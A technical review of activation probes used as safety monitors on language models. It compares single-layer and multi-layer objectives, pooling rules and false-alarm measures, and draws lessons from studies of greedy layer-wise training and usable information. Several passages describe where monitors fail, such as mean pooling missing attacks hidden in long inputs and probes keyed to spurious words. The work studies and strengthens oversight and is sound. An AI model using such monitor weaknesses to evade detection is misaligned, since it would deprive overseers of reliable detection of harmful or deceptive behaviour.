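# Single-layer and whole-network objectives for probes and monitors of model internals

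## Probes, layers and what a training objective covers

A large language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called the layer's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and estimates whether the text has some property, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack or whether an answer is deceptive. Training adjusts the probe while the network stays frozen. Because the network computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation, and developers have begun to build probes into monitors, which flag harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour in a model that people are using. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for Claude in which a probe screens all traffic, and *Building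 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes in Gemini.

Most probes read a single layer. Whether they lose anything by ignoring the others depends on how layers pass information along and on what the probe's training rewards.

### The residual stream

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, h_0. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds that update to them:

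h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l stands for the activations that enter layer l, and f_l for everything the layer computes. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, split f_l into two steps: attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Written out in full, the recursion gives

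h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

so the activations at any depth equal the starting vector plus everything the layers below have added. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer adds something that cancels it. But a probe at layer 40 receives only the total. It has no access to the separate terms, whereas a classifier with both layer 20 and layer 40 as input could subtract one from the other and isolate what the twenty layers between them contributed.

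### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a given vector lies along it. To find w and b, developers collect texts with labels, y = 1 for the property and y = 0 for its absence, and minimise the cross-entropy loss

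−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over the examples. This loss punishes confident mistakes hardest. A probability of 0.6 on a harmless text costs 0.92, and a probability of 0.99 costs 4.6. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each, a single-layer probe has 8,193 adjustable numbers, against 70 billion frozen ones.

Information is readable at a layer if a simple classifier, or probe, can recover it from that layer's activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information, and that the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. The first problem is acceptable in a monitor, which only has to detect the property, but the second is more serious. For example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*,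 trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to identify conversations in which a mistake could do real harm. One probe flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

### From token scores to one score

A linear probe yields a score for every token, s_t = w·h_t + b, but a monitor has to decide about a whole text. Some pooling rule must turn many scores into one. These are the rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared:

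| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of s_t over all tokens |
| Last token | s_t at the final token |
| Maximum | largest s_t anywhere in the text |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of s_t over any window of fixed length |
| Softmax | average of s_t, with weights proportional to exp(s_t/φ) for a chosen φ |
| Attention | average of v·h_t, with weights proportional to exp(q·h_t), where training sets both q and v |

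In their tests, attention, softmax and the mean did best and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context throughout it. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of deception by AI agents that operate software, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead scored each agent's run by its highest token score, which suits a task where a lie may be confined to one sentence of a long log.

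On long inputs, the pooling rule can determine whether a monitor works. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues noted in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that averaging hides a short dangerous passage in a long harmless text. They left training unchanged but switched at run time to the maximum of an exponential moving average, a running score that gives recent tokens the most weight. Kramár and colleagues tested both rules on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts of similar length. The one with the moving average missed under 2% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts.

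Pooling combines activations across tokens, and a classifier can also combine them across layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, treats these as separate design choices and describes most earlier designs as doing one or the other, while its own does both. A comparison between one layer and many therefore isolates the effect of using more layers only if the pooling rule stays the same.

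### Scores and false alarms

Researchers most often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common positives are in the test set.

Macro-F1 measures the quality of a monitor's decisions at a chosen threshold. For one class, F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cases correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 10 of 1,000 texts are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Its F1 is 0.995 on the harmless class and 0 on the harmful one, so its macro-F1 is about 0.5.

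Neither number is enough to judge whether a monitor is fit for use, because harmful traffic is rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If a service handles a million conversations and a thousand are harmful, a monitor with those rates catches 430 and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 24 is correct. AUROC does not show this because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates nobody would accept. In the extreme case, if 5% of harmless texts score above every harmful one and the other 95% score below them all, AUROC is 0.95 but the monitor catches nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate.

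Developers evaluate and tune probes with measures that emphasize false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the area under the curve only for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the low end. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds with a loss in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The production system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*, flagged 0.05% of queries during a month's trial on live traffic. A probe that only passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier can have a higher false-alarm rate, since its false alarms use extra computation but users don't see them. McKenzie and colleagues consider rates of 20% to 40% workable for such probes.

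### What Alain and Bengio saw across depth

Fitting a probe at every layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once, and they blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the network so that training the probes would not change it. Their networks classified images, and they trained each probe to predict the same classes.

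One of these networks was ResNet-50, whose blocks add updates to a running sum much as a transformer's layers do. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate was 0.99 on the raw input, hardly better than guessing. It fell to 0.94 after the first block, 0.57 after the twelfth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, at a point where the network shrinks the image. The error also fell smoothly in a second network, Inception v3.

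The regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, because nothing in the training requires it. Both networks learned end to end, with gradients from a loss at the output reaching every layer, though Inception v3 also had an auxiliary classifier on a side branch that contributed to the training. A loss at the output directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Separability in earlier layers is a by-product and may not appear. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer network, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a shortcut around its first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through the bypassed layers.

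Probe error rates fell at later layers, even though those layers held no more information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot hold more information about the input than that layer did, a result known as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network mainly rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The inequality also holds for a transformer if all token positions are counted together, since attention can bring information to one position from others. A classifier that already has every token's activations at layer 20 therefore gains no new information about the input from layer 40, though the information may be easier to use there.

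Their result does not carry over unchanged to monitors, because their probes predicted the same labels that the network had learned to produce. A language model learns to predict text, which does not require deception or danger to become steadily easier to detect in layers closer to the output.

### From local to global objectives

A training objective is local if it is computed from one layer alone, and global if it depends on several layers jointly or on the network's final output. Monitors range from local to global, and they differ in which activations enter the loss and which parameters training may change.

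A single-layer probe has the most local objective. Its loss uses only the activations h_l, and training changes only the probe's parameters w and b. Developers choose l outside the loss, either by fitting the same probe at every layer and keeping the best (a layer sweep) or by rule of thumb.

Averaged probes draw on several layers without training them together. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fit a probe at each layer, keep the K probes that do best in cross-validation and average their probabilities:

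p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)/K

The final score now depends on K layers, but the objective is still local because each probe was trained with a separate loss computed from its own layer. Since the other probes' errors don't affect that loss, a probe can't learn to compensate for them.

In a joint readout, one classifier learns from several layers at once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the same formula as for a single-layer probe, except that h becomes the concatenated activations of the chosen layers. The score, w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + b, is again a sum of one term per layer, but the fitting differs. The loss depends on the whole sum, so the weights on one layer can cancel noise that comes in through another. The network remains frozen, and training changes only the classifier's weights. There are many more of these than in a single-layer probe, about 655,000 for all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B.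 The same labelled examples have to determine all of them, so the classifier can more easily fit accidents of the training set.

A developer can also widen the objective by changing the features that the classifier reads. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It usually learns to reproduce the activations of one layer, which is a local goal. A developer can instead feed its reconstruction back into the network, run the remaining layers and penalise any change in the output. The loss then depends on every later layer, although training still changes only the dictionary. Harm labels are used only afterwards, when someone fits a probe to the finished features.

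An end-to-end monitor has the most global objective, because its training also changes weights inside the network it reads. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrain the model's final layers in a separate branch to avoid side effects on the main model. The loss is computed from the branch's output, and its gradient reaches every retrained layer. This training can make a property readable even if it was hard to separate from others in the frozen network. The branch adds at least one layer's worth of computation per token.

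A wider objective can use more information, but it does not necessarily produce a better monitor. It is unclear whether monitors trained with narrower objectives miss harmful cases that a wider one would catch at a false-alarm rate acceptable in deployment. This matters a great deal when a probe decides which conversations a stronger classifier will examine, because the classifier never sees a harmful exchange that the probe fails to flag. If the information needed to detect harm cannot be read at the chosen layer, lowering the probe's threshold mostly adds false alarms. But a developer who unnecessarily reads every layer or retrains part of the network has more weights to fit and may add computation for every token the model processes.

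## What training networks layer by layer has shown

Long before developers built monitors from probes, researchers studied what a network loses when each layer learns from a local objective. Their experiments are relevant to monitors because this kind of training attaches a small classifier to each layer, and a single-layer probe has the same form as that classifier. However, the networks were mostly image classifiers, and none of the researchers built a monitor in these studies.

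### One block at a time

Greedy layer-wise training builds a network from the bottom up, in blocks of one or more layers:

1. Attach a small classifier, the auxiliary head, to the output of the first block.
2. Train the block and its head together to predict the labels.
3. Freeze the block and throw the head away.
4. Treat the frozen block's outputs as the data for the next block, and repeat. The last head stays on as the network's output.

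Let F_l stand for everything block l computes, θ_l for its weights, h_l for the activations it produces and g_l for its head. End-to-end training has one loss, computed at the top:

L_E2E = average of ℓ(g_L(h_L), y)

Here ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the weights of all L blocks together. Layer-wise training has one loss for each block:

L_l = average of ℓ(g_l(F_l(stop(h_(l−1)))), y)

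Training on L_l adjusts only θ_l and the head. The function stop passes its input forward unchanged but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, compare the two losses in a similar way, but they train all the blocks at the same time instead of one after another. In both versions, block 1's gradient never depends on what block 2 could do with block 1's output.

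The practical advantage of layer-wise training is that it stores only one block's activations at a time, while end-to-end training has to store every layer's until the backward pass uses them. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, also proved that under mild conditions a new block need not raise the training error, since it could copy its input. The network can still stop improving well short of what end-to-end training would reach.

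### From pretraining to ImageNet

In the mid-2000s, deep networks were hard to train, and greedy layer-by-layer training was one way to do it. Researchers wanted depth partly because circuit theory suggests that deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer elements than shallow ones, sometimes exponentially fewer, as Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues noted in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*.

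Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, stacked restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer models that learn the statistics of their input. They trained the first on images of handwritten digits, froze its weights, converted every image into hidden-layer activations and trained the next machine on those. This layer-by-layer training supplied only a starting point, and a further stage of training adjusted the weights throughout the network. The finished network, with three hidden layers, misread 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits in the MNIST collection, compared with 1.5% for the best networks trained by backpropagation without special tailoring to the task. Bengio and colleagues also tried using labels in the layer-by-layer stage, but according to Belilovsky and colleagues this brought no clear benefit as a starting point. By 2012 better techniques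 had made it unnecessary to start by training layer by layer.

Belilovsky and colleagues used only greedy training on ImageNet, with no joint tuning afterwards. They compared a linear auxiliary head with heads that had one or two extra convolutional layers before the linear step. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five highest-ranked.

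| Network and training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, greedy, linear heads | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| 8 layers, greedy, heads with one extra layer | 65.7% | 86.3% |
| 8 layers, greedy, heads with two extra layers | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG-11, greedy, heads with two extra layers | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11, end to end | 67.9% | 88.0% |

Even with linear heads, greedy training beat the 56.5% accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. With the larger heads, it matched end-to-end training on VGG-11, a standard 11-layer design. But larger heads also make the objective less local, because each block learns to produce good input for a small network, as it would have to in the finished model. VGG-11 is also shallow compared with ResNet-152, which reached 78.3% when trained end to end. Belilovsky and colleagues left greedy training of networks like ResNet-152 to later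 work.

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) does without the backward pass altogether. Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of its squared activations, and treats an example as positive with probability

p(positive) = sigmoid(a_1² + a_2² + … − τ)

where τ is a threshold. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes how to make the examples for a labelled image set: write the correct label into the first few pixels for a positive example, and a wrong label for a negative one. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to raise its goodness on the positives and lower it on the negatives. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) puts the method's accuracy at around 92% on MNIST and 81% on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out a side effect.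 Positive and negative examples differ only in the label, so a layer learns to ignore features that do not correlate with it, even if a later layer could have combined those features into something useful.

### Information collapse

The same problem occurs when each block has an ordinary classifier as its head. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split ResNet-32, an image classifier with residual connections, into blocks with a linear head on each. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Trained end to end, the network misclassified 7.37% of the test images. The error rate rose to 10.30% with two blocks and 24.59% with sixteen.

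Wang and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier at every layer, much as Alain and Bengio had done. In the early layers, the classifiers were far more accurate on the greedy networks than on the end-to-end one. After the first block or two, accuracy hardly rose in the greedy networks but kept rising in the end-to-end network, which overtook them.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's activations h contain about the input image x, written I(h, x), and about the label y, written I(h, y). To estimate I(h, x), they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from h and measured how well it did. To estimate I(h, y), they trained a new ResNet-32 on h and used its test accuracy. Strictly, this accuracy measures what a network can learn to extract from a limited number of examples, but they used the same measure for every layer.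 In the end-to-end network, I(h, x) fell gradually with depth while I(h, y) stayed level, so the network discarded detail about the image but kept the information it needed to predict the label. In the greedy networks, both quantities fell within the first few blocks.

Training a network layer by layer can cause information collapse. A short block with a simple head can't use all the information in the image that is relevant to the label, and its loss doesn't penalize discarding the rest. By the data processing inequality, later blocks can't recover what was discarded, however large they are.

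Sakamoto and Sato give a toy example of this. Points of one class lie on a circle of radius 3, mostly on the right, and points of the other lie on a circle of radius 1, mostly on the left. A network with several layers can separate the classes perfectly by distance from the centre. But suppose a linear first layer is trained on its own, with a linear head and a penalty on large weights. On average the classes differ only from left to right, so the gradient strengthens the horizontal direction, while the penalty shrinks the vertical one to zero. The layer therefore maps the plane onto a line. Points near the middle of that line could have come from either circle, and later layers cannot recover which.

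The remedy of Wang and colleagues, the InfoPro loss (for "information propagation"), makes each block keep as much about the input as possible while dropping what has no bearing on the label. Let r be the label-irrelevant factor about which h holds the most information. The ideal loss is

α[−I(h, x) + β·I(h, r)]

Nobody can compute I(h, r) directly, but it has a ceiling. Because r is independent of the label, I(h, r) ≤ I(h, x) − I(h, y). Putting the ceiling in place of I(h, r) gives

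−λ_1·I(h, x) − λ_2·I(h, y), with λ_1 = α(1 − β) and λ_2 = αβ

In practice, every block except the last gets a decoder as well as a classifier, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the decoder's reconstruction error and the classifier's error. Setting λ_1, the weight on the reconstruction error, to zero removes the decoder and gives greedy training. The table shows test errors for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The middle column is for a greedy method with the same larger classifier as InfoPro but no decoder. The InfoPro column is for the better of its two variants, which trains the features of same-class images to be similar.

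| Blocks | Greedy, linear head | Greedy, larger head | InfoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 12.75% |

When a network is split into sixteen blocks, greedy training with a linear head on each block gives accuracy 17.2 percentage points lower than end-to-end training. InfoPro recovers 11.8 of those points, but a larger head alone recovers 8.4, so much of the gap came from training each block with a very simple classifier. With only two blocks, InfoPro matched or slightly beat end-to-end training on ImageNet and used about 40% less memory. For ResNet-101, its error was 21.85%, compared with 22.03% for end-to-end training.

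The residual connections in these networks did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy fell less in DenseNet, where layers also receive the separate outputs of earlier layers. With sixteen blocks and linear heads, DenseNet's error rose from 4.61% to 10.41%, while the error of ResNet-110, a network of similar depth, rose from 6.50% to 18.92%. The two designs differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that direct access to earlier layers limits the loss of accuracy.

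### Different roles for different layers

Sakamoto and Sato found that layer-wise training benefits little from extra depth. On CIFAR-10, going from VGG-11 to the much deeper ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 91.5% to 94.7% with end-to-end training, but only from 89.3% to 90.4% with local cross-entropy losses and the best head they tried. As in the work of Wang and colleagues, linear probe accuracy jumped in the early layers and then levelled off.

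Sakamoto and Sato tested whether the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained layer by layer had failed to use information that was still available. They kept the layers up to the point where probe accuracy flattened and retrained everything above it end to end. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for a network trained end to end from the start, so most of the missing information had already been lost before the retrained layers.

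Sakamoto and Sato also tracked how strongly each layer's activations depended on the input and on the label, using the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that is easier to estimate than mutual information. In an end-to-end ResNet-18, both kinds of dependence fell in the middle layers during training, while the layers nearest the output stayed strongly dependent on the label. Sakamoto and Sato call this pattern layer-role differentiation. Under layer-wise training, every layer changed in much the same way, and both kinds of dependence fell even near the output. The middle layers of end-to-end networks depended more strongly on the label than those of layer-wise networks, although a linear classifier separated the classes less well using the end-to-end activations.

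It is less clear that preserving information solves the problem. When Sakamoto and Sato added a term to each layer's loss that rewarded dependence on the input, the dependence rose as intended but accuracy fell. In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lyu, Wu and Du (2025) instead added a term that penalises each layer for retaining too much information. They report accuracy comparable to end-to-end training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

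These results conflict less than they seem to, because Sakamoto and Sato applied the same term with the same strength at every layer, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned the weights separately for the first and the second-to-last block. Wang and colleagues found that the earlier block did best with little weight on the label and the later one with more. The difference between the blocks' objectives may have helped as much as the preservation itself.

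Lyu and colleagues also argue that layer-by-layer and end-to-end training differ less than they seem to, because end-to-end networks settle from the bottom up. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the early layers came close to their final state long before the later ones did. But the order in which layers settle doesn't show what they learn, since an early layer that settles first has still learned from a gradient that passed through every layer above it.

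### Wider layers

If a local objective makes a layer discard information it cannot use, a wider layer might discard less. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tested this with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. They trained networks on two altered versions of each CIFAR-10 image. The main loss, Barlow Twins, rewarded features that agreed across the two versions without duplicating one another. To score a trained network, they gave each test image the most common label among the 200 training images with the most similar features.

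At the standard width, a four-layer network scored 67.7% after end-to-end training and 63.6% after greedy training. Mansur and Zylberberg then multiplied the number of channels in every layer by up to 32. At sixteen times the standard width the two methods scored almost the same, and at thirty-two times greedy training scored 78.3% and end-to-end training 75.4%. The greedy networks overtook the others in all three training runs. Mansur and Zylberberg had chosen the training settings to suit end-to-end learning, which did not favour the greedy networks.

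Part of the reversal occurs because end-to-end networks get worse late in training. In one run at the greatest width, accuracy peaked at 77.4% about a quarter of the way through and then fell to 75.4%. Decaying the learning rate raised final accuracy to 77.1%, leaving greedy training ahead by just over one percentage point.

The result is weaker in deeper networks. With eight layers, a sixteenfold increase in width raised greedy accuracy by 12 points and end-to-end accuracy by less than 0.1, which left the final scores nearly equal. But the end-to-end network's best accuracy during training was still higher. End-to-end training also kept a small lead in the widest four-layer network under a different self-supervised loss, SimCLR (76.2% to 75.9%). The networks had no residual connections and learned from small images, so these results are weak grounds for expecting the same of an 80-layer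 transformer.

Mansur and Zylberberg also found that in the widest four-layer networks, end-to-end training reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than greedy training but led to worse classification. Past a certain point, a lower loss no longer meant better classification.

### Auxiliary heads and probes

A probe on a frozen network has the same form as an auxiliary head and can have the same loss. In greedy training, the gradient passes through the head and updates the block to suit that head. A probe's gradient, however, updates only the probe, so fitting it cannot cause information collapse in the network, and a developer who fits a bad probe can fit another.

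This makes the main numbers from studies of greedy training a poor guide to monitors. The 17 points that ResNet-32 lost measure damage to the network, not how much a single-layer probe misses. The width result doesn't transfer directly either, since extra width repairs a kind of damage that probes never cause. A language model trained to predict text with a loss at its output is trained end to end, so the studies' findings about end-to-end networks, such as the uneven roles of their layers, are more relevant. But as with Alain and Bengio's networks, training and probing mostly used the same labels.

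Collapse can recur inside the monitor, though, when a developer selects or compresses features one layer at a time before combining them. SIREN, a detector of harmful text, selects neurons layer by layer, then feeds them all to one classifier. A sparse autoencoder with a local loss compresses one layer without taking the others into account. Averaged probes compress the most, because they reduce each layer to a single probability.

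An invented example shows what such a step can lose. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. One layer has a feature a = y + n, where n is normally distributed random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Another layer has a feature b = n. A classifier that uses only a is right about 69% of the time. On its own, b doesn't predict the label, so any procedure that ranks features by how well they predict the label within their own layer will discard it. But a classifier with both features can compute a − b, which equals y, and is right every time. Once the selection step has dropped b, training the final classifier for longer won't help, just as retraining the upper layers of ResNet-50 recovered little.

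The damage is easy to undo because the activations are still there. A developer who suspects the selection rule can loosen it and refit the classifier, whereas a collapsed network has to be retrained from the first affected block. The damage can also be small. During greedy training, Belilovsky and colleagues cut each new layer from 128 filters to 64 and retrained the head on what remained. The finished network scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10, against 87.5% for a network of the same size trained end to end. But a monitor that keeps a few dozen of 8,192 numbers discards far more than half of each layer. The width experiments suggest that a monitor that keeps more features from each layer should lose less, at a greater risk of overfitting. None of these studies settles how that trade-off works out for monitors.

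InfoPro suggests another safeguard, making each layer's features preserve more information than the label seems to need. An ordinary sparse autoencoder already does this to some extent. Its training uses no labels, so it doesn't favour features that predict harm by themselves, and it loses only the information it reconstructs badly.

Separately trained readouts can be more accurate when combined. Belilovsky and colleagues averaged the predictions of the heads at all depths, doubling the weight from each layer to the next. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.1% to 59.3% with linear heads, and from 69.7% to 71.6% with the largest heads. The heads' mistakes differed enough for averaging to help. Averaging could also help probes at different layers of a frozen model, though it can't recover a signal like the one in a − b.

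The Barlow Twins result is a reason for caution about monitors that do train part of the network. A global objective gives training more ways to reduce the loss on the developer's examples, but whether the monitor improves in use depends on how closely those examples resemble the traffic it will monitor.

The lesson that carries over best to probes is that a layer can serve later layers well without being the one where a linear classifier does best. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Belilovsky and colleagues, linear heads made the classes separable fastest in the early layers, but separability then levelled off lower than in networks with larger heads. Wang and colleagues found that a fresh ResNet-32 could recover the labels from some early layers where a linear classifier did poorly. A developer building a single-layer monitor can still pick the layer with the best score, because nothing comes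 after the probe. But a low score in a layer sweep doesn't show that the layer lacks the information, so a developer who uses the sweep to choose layers for a joint readout may leave out one that would have helped in combination with the others.

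## When several layers together reveal more than any one of them

One argument against reading several layers is that every layer has the same information about the text, and so about any label that depends only on the text. By the data processing inequality, the activations of a whole text at layer 40 contain nothing about the text that was missing at layer 20. Later layers could still lose information, as happens in information collapse, but language models seem to lose nothing. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a transformer's final layer, meaning that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights. They also searched for exceptions and found none in billions of comparisons across six models. If this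 one vector identifies the prompt, so do all the activations of any earlier layer taken together, because the network computes the vector from them.

The argument is correct, but it has little bearing on probes. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. It works from left to right, running the network on one vocabulary entry after another until the computed activations match the observed ones. A linear probe, by contrast, computes a single weighted sum of the activations, so it can use only information that is already encoded along a direction, and this encoding changes with depth.

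The argument also treats all token positions as one object, while probes usually combine them crudely. A linear probe with mean pooling, for example, depends only on the average of the token vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so if the starting vectors do not encode position, the two sentences have the same average at layer 0 and no probe on that average can distinguish them. Attention then copies information about earlier words into the vectors of later ones, which makes the averages differ.

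### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the question of what the data contain with the question of what a given class of predictors can extract. Let V be the class, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after observing X is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f(y|x) that any predictor f in V can reach

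and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y for a predictor that ignores X, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. For linear probes, H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy loss of the best possible probe, so every probing experiment already estimates it. If V contains all functions, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies, but the inequality doesn't apply for a narrower class.

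Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But for a reader with limited computation, the encrypted message has almost no usable information until it is decrypted. A network's layers can likewise create usable information for a probe, and they can also remove it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's activations on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with an average advantage of 2% to 16% depending on the model.

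The objection therefore fails for probes, because a second layer can make more information usable without adding any. But usable information depends on the best predictor in the class, which a developer has to find from limited examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information by a term that grows with the richness of the class and another that shrinks with the number of examples. A classifier with twice as many inputs may therefore have more usable information but estimate it less accurately.

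### Measuring what another layer adds

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. If C is the set of layers that a classifier already reads, the usable information that layer l adds is

I_V(h_l→Y | C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C and h_l)

Two probes can be used to estimate what a new layer adds to the baseline activations B. One takes B joined to the new layer's activations, and the other takes B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores is the new layer's contribution. The more common procedure fits one probe to B and another to the new layer and subtracts their scores, which can be misleading. If the new layer encodes only the cases that B gets wrong, and B gets most cases right, the layer looks worse than B even though the two together would be perfect.

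Hewitt and colleagues used the starting word vectors as B and asked what the later layers add. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer language model, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word itself fades there, while the part that depends on context remains until much deeper layers. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment, which is closer to what a monitor looks for because it is a property of the whole sentence. They did not condition one deep layer on another, which is the comparison a developer would need to choose layers for a monitor.

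Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, measured contributions cumulatively in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Their classifier for depth l reads a weighted average of all layers from 0 to l,

h = γ(s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_l·h_l)

where training sets the overall scale γ and the weights s, which are positive and add up to 1. The contribution of layer l is the gain in score over the classifier that stops one layer earlier:

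Δ_l = Score(l) − Score(l−1)

For most of the eight linguistic tasks, the largest gains came in roughly the first seven layers. Performance on tasks that depend more on meaning kept improving almost to the top layer. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT's early layers favoured reading Toronto as a city, and later layers changed this to a sports team once the verb's role was clear.

Cumulative scores have two weaknesses as evidence about monitors. A large Δ_l may mean only that layer l is better than the earlier layers, in which case a probe on layer l alone would do as well. The method also can't subtract one layer from another, because it gives every layer a positive weight and feeds the weighted average to one classifier. Tenney and colleagues saw scores fall when they added the last layer or two, which they attributed to overfitting. In theory, an extra input can't reduce usable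 information, because a predictor can ignore it, but a trained classifier may not learn to do so.

### Four toy cases

Whether a monitor needs joint training depends on how the layers' signals and errors are related. Suppose the monitor can read one number, a, from one layer and another, b, from a second layer. The signal s is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, which are equally common. The noise terms n, n_1 and n_2 are standard normal. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other bit. The table shows the AUROC of the best classifier of each kind.

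| Toy case | Best single layer | Averaged probes | Joint linear readout | Joint nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise: a = s + n_1, b = s + n_2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both bits: the label is "a and b" | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared noise: a = s + n, b = n | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one bit: the label is "a or b, but not both" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

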